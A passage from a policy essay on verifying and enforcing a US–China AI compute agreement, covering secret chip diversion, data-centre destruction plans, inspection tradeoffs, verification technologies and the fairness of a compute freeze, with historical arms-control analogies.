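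The paper treats both secret cheating and open collapse as serious risks. Its median estimate is that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of the world's total, the diverted share would be around 130,000 today, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. If a cheater could keep diverting the same share while world compute grew a hundredfold, its hidden stock would grow a hundredfold too.

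According to Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, Plan A expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and expects that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is much longer than Gan's 12 months, partly because Gan's follower only has to overtake a frontier that has stopped moving. One of Plan A's authors still gives about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake AI development under the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act.

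They consider open breakdown more likely. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman cites their estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that would be about 6% a year. Alexander's precedents are not encouraging. The START treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

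Plan A therefore tries to make the additional compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, beside China, and China would build its own in Canada, beside the United States. The chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival to keep working. If the deal broke down, neither side could defend its sites so far from home, and each would wreck its own equipment as it left so that the rival could not seize it. Plan A favours such exposed places because the two sides might go to war over sites nearer home, or be tempted to leave the compute there intact.

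Both countries would then fall back on their much smaller reserve stocks, which keep the earlier 10:1 ratio. In Gan's terms, if a deal fails, the plan is meant to restore a long response window by removing the compute that had shortened it.

### Whether anyone would destroy them

Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres invite attack. Nuclear forces deter partly because enough of them would survive a first strike. Data centres in Mongolia would not survive one, so in a crisis each government might want to seize or sabotage the other's sites first, or might respond to a false alarm by attacking before it lost its own. Striking first doesn't save the attacker's own data centres, so the objection is weaker where both sides would lose nearly everything, but it is stronger if one side believes it can disable the other's ability to retaliate. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to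 host these vulnerable sites.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that there is no clear alarm for a dangerous burst of AI research. Radar can detect a missile launch, but only experts, who may disagree, could say whether a rival had begun such a burst. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same point about proposals to deter a race by threatening sabotage, which depend on each state knowing how advanced the other's AI is. A government could also use the threat of destroying both sides' data centres for unrelated purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by triggering that destruction even if nobody had cheated.

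Forethought mainly worries that neither government would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres after a breach. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage China from responding to an American breach, since China would lose its own data centres. By then the American government might also have copied its new models and methods to a safe place. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would have to destroy chip factories and automated industry as well, which by the late 2030s could mean most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

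Plan A accepts some of this danger because extra compute would let developers use less efficient AI designs that are easier to monitor. Forethought sees the benefit but leans towards pausing hardware first and raising capability slowly through software. Governments could still build more chips later if they needed them, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

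## Monitoring that reveals too much

Inspectors who can tell whether a rival is cheating usually learn other things too, such as where its defences are weak. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it means to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency–security tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms agreements. For AI, the tradeoff is fairly mild when inspectors count chips and severe when they check what the chips are doing.

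### Two conditions for a deal

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, a builder and an inspector, which divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The builder could arm in secret, and the inspector wants to prevent this. In each period the inspector either offers the builder a share of the prize or starts a conflict, which could be a war, sanctions or an arms race. If the inspector makes an offer, the builder decides whether to let inspectors in, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Both sides see a success immediately. The inspector detects a failed investment with probability τ, which is higher if the builder has let inspectors in.

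Without a deal, the builder keeps inspectors out and invests. Under a deal, the inspector makes more generous offers and the builder doesn't arm. The deal has to meet two conditions.

The first is transparency. What the builder expects to lose by being found out must be at least as large as its expected gain from trying:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(Wₙ − P) − k

Here δ is the discount factor and S is what the two sides together save by keeping the deal. Wₙ is what the builder would get from a conflict once armed, and P is what it gets if it is caught and punished.

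The second condition is security. The inspector must not gain so much from what it learns that it would rather attack:

W(τ) + [λWₙ + (1 − λ)V − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the inspector would get by attacking while the builder is open to inspection, and it rises as inspections reveal more. The term in square brackets is what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where V is the builder's payoff if that attempt fails. If these two amounts add up to more than the whole prize, no division of it will satisfy both sides.

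For example, let δ be 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 in total. A conflict now would give the inspector 6.5 and the builder 3, and destroy 0.5. Once armed, the builder would get 7 from a conflict. Each attempt to arm reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds one time in ten. The inspector's own spies and satellites would detect 20% of failed attempts. Suppose that each further 10 percentage points of detection also shifts 0.1 of the value of a conflict from the builder to the inspector, because the inspector learns how to attack more effectively.

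Deterring the builder then takes a detection rate of at least 63%. But the builder could get 3.29 by expelling the inspectors, so the inspector's value from attacking can't exceed 6.71. Inspections raise that value to the limit at a detection rate of 41%. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so the two sides fight or race, although a deal would have saved them 0.5.

| Value shifted by 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter | Highest detection that is safe | Deal possible? |
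|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 41% | No |
| 0.05 | 57% | 62% | Barely |
| 0.025 | 55% | 100% | Yes |
| Nothing | 53% | 100% | Yes |

The last row illustrates a general result. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect inspections, the inspector would see cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and get similar results. They treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of an arms race, whereas in Gan's model the cost of monitoring ends the agreement.

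### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. They chose these cases because the periods, weapons and states differ widely. They report that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the tradeoff may have caused much less of that spending. The three cases can show that the tradeoff matters in very different conditions, but not how often it decides the outcome.

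Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

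Between the world wars, countries could check the limits on battleships using spies and newspapers, but armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown France how little the guarantee was worth.

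The United States and the Soviet Union weighed the same risks before they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In 1986 it began work on a narrower plan, with inspectors at a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this plan, but both sides thought it good enough to sign the treaty.

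Debs and Monteiro read the Iraq case differently, arguing that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that American investigators did establish this after the invasion, at modest cost. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government could no longer keep them out, so their success doesn't show that inspectors could have done the same while Saddam ruled.

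Scholars also disagree about why SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, credit a change in how the Soviet Union based its missiles. In 1964, when talks on a freeze failed, the Soviet Union launched its missiles and its space rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell them apart from space rockets.

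A study presented at Harvard's Belfer Center poses a more basic challenge. It used declassified records on four exotic Cold War technologies and found that governments sometimes sought limits they could not verify, depending on how useful they expected the technology to be to them. Vaynman's own later work, which CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement* introduces, links agreements with intensive verification to political volatility. The tradeoff is therefore one obstacle among several, and governments that doubt AI's military value might sign an agreement with weaker checks than the model requires.

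### When civilian and military uses look alike

To find out which technologies make the tradeoff worst, Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

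| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restrict inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they studied that fall into it, only biotechnology became the subject of an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The superpowers failed three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a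 comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help might expose too much about American satellites.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Inspectors would have to look inside an AI system to tell whether it was built for war, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies, such an inspection could reveal a great deal about both.

This is a good argument against limits on military AI but a weaker one against a cap on all AI chips, because inspectors who count every chip do not need to know which ones the army uses. Vaynman and Volpe's data leave out components such as microprocessors, so they don't test this kind of limit. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the great powers in the interwar period, a ban on manufacturing any motor vehicles. It would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have hurt the civilian economy.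 A compute cap has the same drawback, though a high cap would do civilians much less harm than a ban.

### What inspectors would learn about AI

The main evidence on AI comes from two surveys of verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assessed how ready each method was. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examined which agreements states could verify against a determined cheat without exposing secrets. The table combines their findings.

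| Method | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | The size of the stock and where it is | Usable now |
| Measuring power use | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Usable now, but weak evidence |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | The layout of the data centre | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Chips that report their own location | An approximate location | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
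| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Fairly quick to set up |
| Repeating a sample of the computing | Methods, data and finished models, unless sealed | Needs years of development |
| Testing a rival's models | Their abilities, and the models themselves unless sealed | Early tools exist, but states might break them |

Counting chips is the least revealing of the strong methods. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure that nothing moves, all without seeing any code. A count can still reveal a secret, as an inspection of Britain's empty stores would have done. Washington would learn from an honest count of Chinese chips how well its export controls were working, and China might prefer to keep that secret.

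The locations of AI chips are more sensitive than their total number. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces which depend on these chips will not want a rival to know where they all are, since an enemy could use that information to plan attacks. They advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They also propose that inspectors check sealed containers of chips, which the owner could then move to secret locations while monitors inside the containers kept working. This idea still needs research.

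Inspectors can confirm that declared chips exist much more easily than they can prove that there are no others. The small number of chip factories helps. If factory and sales records show that a country has acquired 20 million chips, and inspectors find 19.7 million, a secret project can have at most 300,000. That is still several times as many as Horinger holds, and the calculation fails if the country has a secret factory.

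Power readings also reveal little sensitive information, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use them to tell training from other work if a state was trying to disguise the training.

A more promising approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train one model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a slow connection to the outside. They would have to inspect and monitor the cables, but they would never see the code. Slow connections would help to enforce a cap near today's frontier, such as 10^26 FLOP, much better than the 10^24 cap in the treaty that Scher and other MIRI researchers later drafted. At the speed assumed earlier for unmonitored H100s, a group of 128 would take about 50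 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only six months to reach 10^24.

The tradeoff between monitoring and secrecy becomes severe under a low limit, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing to enforce it. They would learn a laboratory's methods from its code. They might also see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who copied those would have the system. If an army used the same data centre to analyse satellite images, the inputs could reveal which targets it was watching.

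### Checking the work without seeing it

Several proposals try to let inspectors learn whether a state is complying without seeing the underlying evidence, much as the sensor at the missile factory would have done. Harack and colleagues describe one such system, which would work roughly as follows.

1. For each job, hardware in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code, data and weights. The string reveals nothing about them, but the owner cannot later substitute different ones without being caught.
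2. The owner sends the real material, in encrypted form, to a second data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitment and test whether the job followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Inspectors would not have to check every job. Suppose a forbidden training run has to be disguised as 500 permitted jobs, and the shared data centre reruns a random 1% of all jobs. The chance that it picks none of the 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

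Parts of this system exist. Some leading AI chips have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a powerful state. Nobody has built the shared data centre, and each government would need to be sure the other's secret test was not a disguised attempt to steal the data. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

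New inspection hardware would be quicker to add beside AI chips than inside them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate devices, such as on network cables, in as little as several months. These devices can use older manufacturing methods, so both states could watch a factory make them. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, and nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would have good reason to worry about hidden functions in an American chip meant to report only on compliance. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie want to attach to AI chips fall in between. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

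More recent estimates still differ. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more doubtful about a quick solution. It examines how to confirm that chips are only running finished models, and it sets three alternative standards:

- a test that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing
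- wiping their memory every few minutes
- repeating their outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry a hidden message.

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view. It proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres to question employees and examine hardware. This would probably catch most large violations and needs no new technology. But it is close to the American proposal of the early 1980s for inspections anywhere at any time, and it would expose the most. The disagreement is mainly about how much exposure governments will accept, since close access can largely substitute for missing technology.

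Some AI developers want the less intrusive tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development.

### Publishing the methods

Plan A deals with the tradeoff by requiring laboratories to publish one of their secrets, their training methods, so that inspectors can't steal them. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares three ways to run research under the deal.

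- Under total research transparency, almost all code and experiments become public, but weights and much of the training data stay secret.
- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site, and only approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves may leave.
- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors move into the site and may neither leave nor send out information.

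The plan recommends the first, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects. Outside experts could then check a company's safety claims, and companies would have less reason to race for methods that competitors could copy the next day.

To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving each research site to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of that data online. At that rate, someone could send out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days by using the whole connection. The limit therefore protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft, or if disguising the model makes sending it take far longer.

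One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much progress would leak and be useful to a secret project. The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute, which a thief could obtain only by stealing weights. Under total transparency, 67% of the progress from algorithms and data would leak, along with 10% of the progress from compute, which gives about 38% overall.

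| Approach | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

These figures are one author's judgements. The figures for algorithms come from the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which calls them "very rough" and says its authors are not security experts. If algorithms and data accounted for 80% of progress instead of half, the total leaked under full transparency would rise to about 56%.

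The ranking is more believable than the numbers, and it explains who would object. Publication hurts the leader most, because it reveals methods the rival lacks. It also changes the balance of power as soon as it begins, whereas sealed inspections are meant to protect each side's secrets. A leader that signed to preserve its position would therefore prefer the sealed equipment, even if it had to wait for it.

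### Which limits states could check

A cap or ratio on chips in declared data centres is the easiest limit to check without too much risk of exposing secrets. Inspectors could begin with today's methods, and the main secrets they might learn would be how many chips each state has and where its data centres are. The more closed state would find even this harder to accept, because its rival starts out knowing less about it. Both states would probably insist on special arrangements for military sites. If these exempted a small number of chips, the exemption would matter less under a high cap than under a low one.

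States could also check a cap on training runs near today's frontier, mostly by restricting the links between chips. They couldn't check a cap of 10^24 FLOP until sealed inspections were possible, unless they accepted foreign inspectors who could read their code. A limit on what models can do, such as Plan A's ceiling on capability, raises the same problem. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that a version of the plan that relied mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

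Limits on military AI are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the chance of verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. A state that wants to restrain a rival's military AI soon would do better to limit how many chips the rival has than to try to verify how its army uses them.

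## Whether a freeze may lock in a lead

Freezing AI chips at present levels would be among the easier limits to verify, but it would preserve the American lead while the treaty lasted. China might refuse such a deal, and the deal might be unfair to China even if it signed. A state can accept an unfair treaty because it expects to do worse without one, or reject a fair one because it expects to win the race.

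### What China could expect without a freeze

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Whether such a threat could work depends on what Beijing expects to happen otherwise. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies. It estimates the ratio in 2030 under two American policies.

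| American policy | China greatly expands chip production | China's expansion is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud companies | 3:1 | 5:1 |
| Strictly enforce controls on chips, smuggling and rentals | 5:1 | 17:1 |

Suppose the two countries signed a freeze in 2027 at 7:1, the peak ratio in Rhodium's figures for the looser policy. China would hold an eighth of their combined compute. If Beijing expected the looser policy to continue, it would refuse, because without a freeze its share would be larger by 2030 whether or not its chip industry succeeded. If it expected strict enforcement, it would expect to end up with a sixth of the total if its factories succeeded and an eighteenth if they failed. A government that cared only about its share would then prefer the freeze if it put the chance of failure above 37.5%.

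The threat of American chip restrictions could make a freeze attractive to Beijing, but only if Beijing doubted its own chip industry. Past restrictions have also made China less dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Each success in that drive weakens the next threat. Washington also may not carry out the threat. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy is more likely than strict enforcement, partly because American officials fear Chinese retaliation.

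The threat also risks provoking Beijing to act before the gap widens, which is the danger the treaty is supposed to remove. Beijing would have more reason to do so if it believed the ratio was about to go from 7:1 to 17:1 but still found the terms unacceptable. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that AI safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest. Keeping them separate would avoid this danger but give up most of Washington's leverage.

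### Suspicion in both capitals

China officially holds that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", in the words of its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative also opposes using technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' progress.

Chinese officials used similar language after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called for "open and inclusive development" and warned against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). State media were blunter. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and the newspaper's *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the American companies wanted to preserve their market dominance.

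Chinese officials seem to hold this suspicion in private too. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

These reactions don't settle how Beijing would respond to a freeze, because nobody had offered one. Amodei wanted China to cooperate in slowing AI while the United States continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the analyst Lizzi Lee asked what such cooperation would look like. A freeze on both countries' chips would at least restrain both. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin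 flatly rejects the common American belief that China would not slow down even if the United States did.

But there is little sign of pressure for restraint inside the Chinese government. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) describes a debate about how to keep political control while adopting AI quickly. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk in a September essay, but his remedies were stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more domestic technology, not a slowdown. Government plans call for the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 90% by 2030. Chinese researchers who worry about losing control of AI appear to have much less influence than the security and industrial ministries. A compute freeze would make the adoption target harder to reach, so Beijing would need a strong reason to accept it.

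Some Americans suspect the opposite. Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey, and it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. President Trump has called efforts to constrain AI a conspiracy that would benefit only China.

If both countries obeyed a freeze, China could not catch up in chips, so the American objection holds only if China cheats or improves its methods faster. The Chinese objection holds even if China does neither, because the freeze would keep it behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, has said he wants to "make sure that we keep that lead". A reliable freeze on chips would help him do that, though the United States would have to stop trying to extend its lead.

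### The case against a permanent freeze

Whether a freeze would be fair is a separate question from whether China would sign it. The argument that a permanent freeze would be unfair has three premises.

1. States are legally equal, so a treaty that makes one of them permanently stronger needs a justification.
2. Being ahead on the baseline date does not provide one, especially if the leader got there partly by denying chips to its rival.
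3. The rival's signature does not provide one either if the rival signed under threat.

The United Nations Charter recognises the "sovereign equality" of its members. This gives every state the same legal standing, but it has never required them to have equal armies, and the Charter itself gives five countries permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. Dividing compute equally between states would entitle Luxembourg to as much as India, while dividing it equally between people would give China about four times as much as the United States. A 10:1 ratio in favour of the United States would give it about 40 times as much compute per person as China. Legal equality therefore does not determine what the ratio should be, but it does mean the United States needs a better reason for a permanent advantage than its own preference.

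The American lead has mixed origins. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, which raised the cost of AI development there, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Tan describe the Biden administration's controls as an attempt to maximize the American advantage in compute. But American companies also designed the leading chips and spent huge sums on them. A state normally has no duty to sell its best technology to a rival, and Chinese companies have smuggled chips and copied American models. Nobody has established how large the gap would be without the American controls and the Chinese smuggling and copying.

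The second premise doesn't depend on an exact answer to that. Even a company that won its market share fairly has no right to stop competitors from growing. A fairly earned lead would justify letting the United States keep its chips, but it wouldn't justify forbidding China to buy or make more.

Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. Some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure as well, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A freeze obtained through the trade threats that Goldstein and Salib recommend would thus probably be valid. The third premise is stronger as a moral claim, since a signature obtained by a threat is weak evidence that the terms are just. It also matters in practice, because a state that signed to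 escape a threat has less reason to stay in the treaty once the threat fades.

### The case for freezing existing levels

A freeze lets each country keep the chips it has, as its supporters can point out, but it also prevents each from acquiring the chips it otherwise would have. If the ratio would have fallen from 7:1 to 3:1 by 2030, the freeze leaves China with half the share of compute it would have had. If the ratio would have risen to 17:1, the freeze leaves China with more than double the share it would have had.

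American policy largely determines whether China faces a ratio of 3:1 or 17:1. If a freeze is judged against what would happen without it, the United States could therefore make almost any freeze look generous by threatening something worse. A fair comparison would have to leave out threats made as bargaining tactics. But the United States also has security reasons for its export controls, and nobody could neatly separate the two motives.

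Speed is a better argument for a freeze. Negotiators could spend years debating how to weigh population, past investment and military need, whereas existing stocks are an obvious level to agree on. They would still need time to count the chips and choose a baseline date, and urgency justifies a freeze only while they negotiate something better.

The strongest argument for accepting unequal terms is that both countries would lose far more in a war or an AI catastrophe. But if they would be equally safe at 10:1 and 4:1, that danger is a reason to make a deal, not a reason to choose one ratio over the other. Philosophers use the example of a rescuer who demands a drowning person's entire fortune. Both are better off after the rescue, but the rescuer has still exploited the other's need. Lower ratios may not be equally safe, however, because near equals have less time to respond to cheating.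 If the leader can show that a large lead makes the agreement more stable, it has a reason for unequal terms that doesn't depend on already being ahead.

Governments also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A government that thinks the risk is small will see the freeze mainly as a limit on its growth, and may reasonably ask for more in return.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, shows that a treaty can give states unequal rights and still last. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

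In return, the treaty protects their right to civilian nuclear technology. Under Article VI, every member also promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. The nuclear powers still have around 12,000.

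The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons received a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process, but they lost the chance to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers did too little to disarm.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations it had wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations of their own, and it objected that the treaty let five countries keep weapons it forbade to everyone else. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the 1998 tests that year in a *Foreign Affairs* essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Fairer terms alone might not have persuaded India to sign, because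 it also had a security motive. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later.

For years China attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the two superpowers to preserve their nuclear monopoly. China joined only in 1992, as one of the treaty's five privileged states.

Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most had good reasons to. Each gained from its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, and many had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them. An AI freeze between the United States and China would offer China neither benefit. China is more like India in 1968, a large state that could build the technology itself and saw a more powerful rival keeping it. The treaty's wide membership is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a freeze, though it suggests that many countries with no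 hope of leading in AI might.

### How the 5:5:3 ratio looked from Japan

Japan's delegation split over the Washington naval ratio. Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60% of the American tonnage, but his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, argued that a sovereign state was entitled to equality and that Japan needed at least 70% to be safe.

Japan's demand for 70% of American naval strength had a military basis. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 10:7 the American fleet would be 43% stronger, just short of that level, but at 10:6 it would be 67% stronger. The freeze on Pacific bases was meant to offset this advantage. Japanese naval officers who distrusted the freeze had a reason to object to the ratio even if they did not care about prestige.

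National pride made the dispute harder to settle. In 1924 the United States barred almost all immigration from Japan, which helped opponents of the naval ratio present it as another insult. In 1934 Japan proposed that the largest navies all have the same upper limit. Britain and the United States refused, arguing that they had longer coastlines to defend and wider commitments, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty.

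The ratio gave opponents of arms control in Japan a complaint simple enough for ordinary people to understand. Resentment of the ratio did not cause Japan's war in China, and a ratio of 10:7 might not have kept Japan in the treaty. But an AI treaty with a 10:1 ratio in its text would give its opponents in Beijing the same kind of simple complaint.

### Allowances based on past emissions

Climate negotiators have faced a similar dispute over who may emit greenhouse gases. Basing each country's allowance on its past emissions is called grandfathering. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did this in effect, because it set industrial countries' targets as percentages of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Critics object that this rewards the countries that polluted most.

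Few philosophers defend the practice. Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of none who did. Luc Bovens offered a limited defence in 2011, based on John Locke's theory of property. He argued that people who began using the atmosphere when there seemed to be plenty for everyone, and who invested on that basis, have some claim to continue when it becomes scarce. Carl Knight has defended a moderate version, arguing that the same low allowance would be a greater hardship for people whose lives already depend on high emissions.

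Both arguments apply to AI in part. Companies built data centres without expecting a limit, and hospitals and businesses now rely on them, so forcing the United States down to China's level would do real harm. But Locke's theory requires people who take something to leave "enough, and as good" for others. That is hard to do with relative power, because one rival's gain is the other's loss. Emissions allowances are less of a contest, since one country's factories do not usually threaten another's survival.

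These defences also don't fully justify a freeze. They are reasons to let the leader keep its existing chips, but an equal cap at the leader's present level would do that and still let the follower grow. To justify stopping the follower too, supporters of a freeze need another argument, such as the danger of more compute in the world or the leader's fear of being overtaken.

### Terms that could make a freeze fairer

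Several terms could give China a reason to accept a freeze and weaken its complaint afterwards. Each would cost the United States something.

| Term | Benefit to China | Cost to the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Second place is not permanent | It can't count on its lead after that date | Both sides prepare for a new race |
| Converging ratio | A guaranteed path towards equality | A smaller lead each year | Revives the fear of a power shift |
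| Shared access to existing AI | Use of better systems without more chips | Exclusive use, and some secrecy | The United States could cut it off |
| Compensation | Money, trade or technology | The payment itself | Doesn't make China safer |
| A voice for third states | Possible allies on the treaty's council | Less control over later decisions | Slower decisions |

An expiry date is the simplest provision to write. But in the earlier worked example, a freeze that postponed a shift in power did not prevent war when it ended and the shift came all at once. States also have to believe the date will hold, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave theirs up when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

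Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or pause specified work when those signs appear. This would avoid fixing their ranking permanently and would restrict the leader little until a warning sign appeared. But the country with the more advanced systems would usually reach the warning signs first, so the two would have to decide whether the follower must stop too. If so, each pause would preserve the lead; otherwise, the leader would be agreeing to let its rival catch up.

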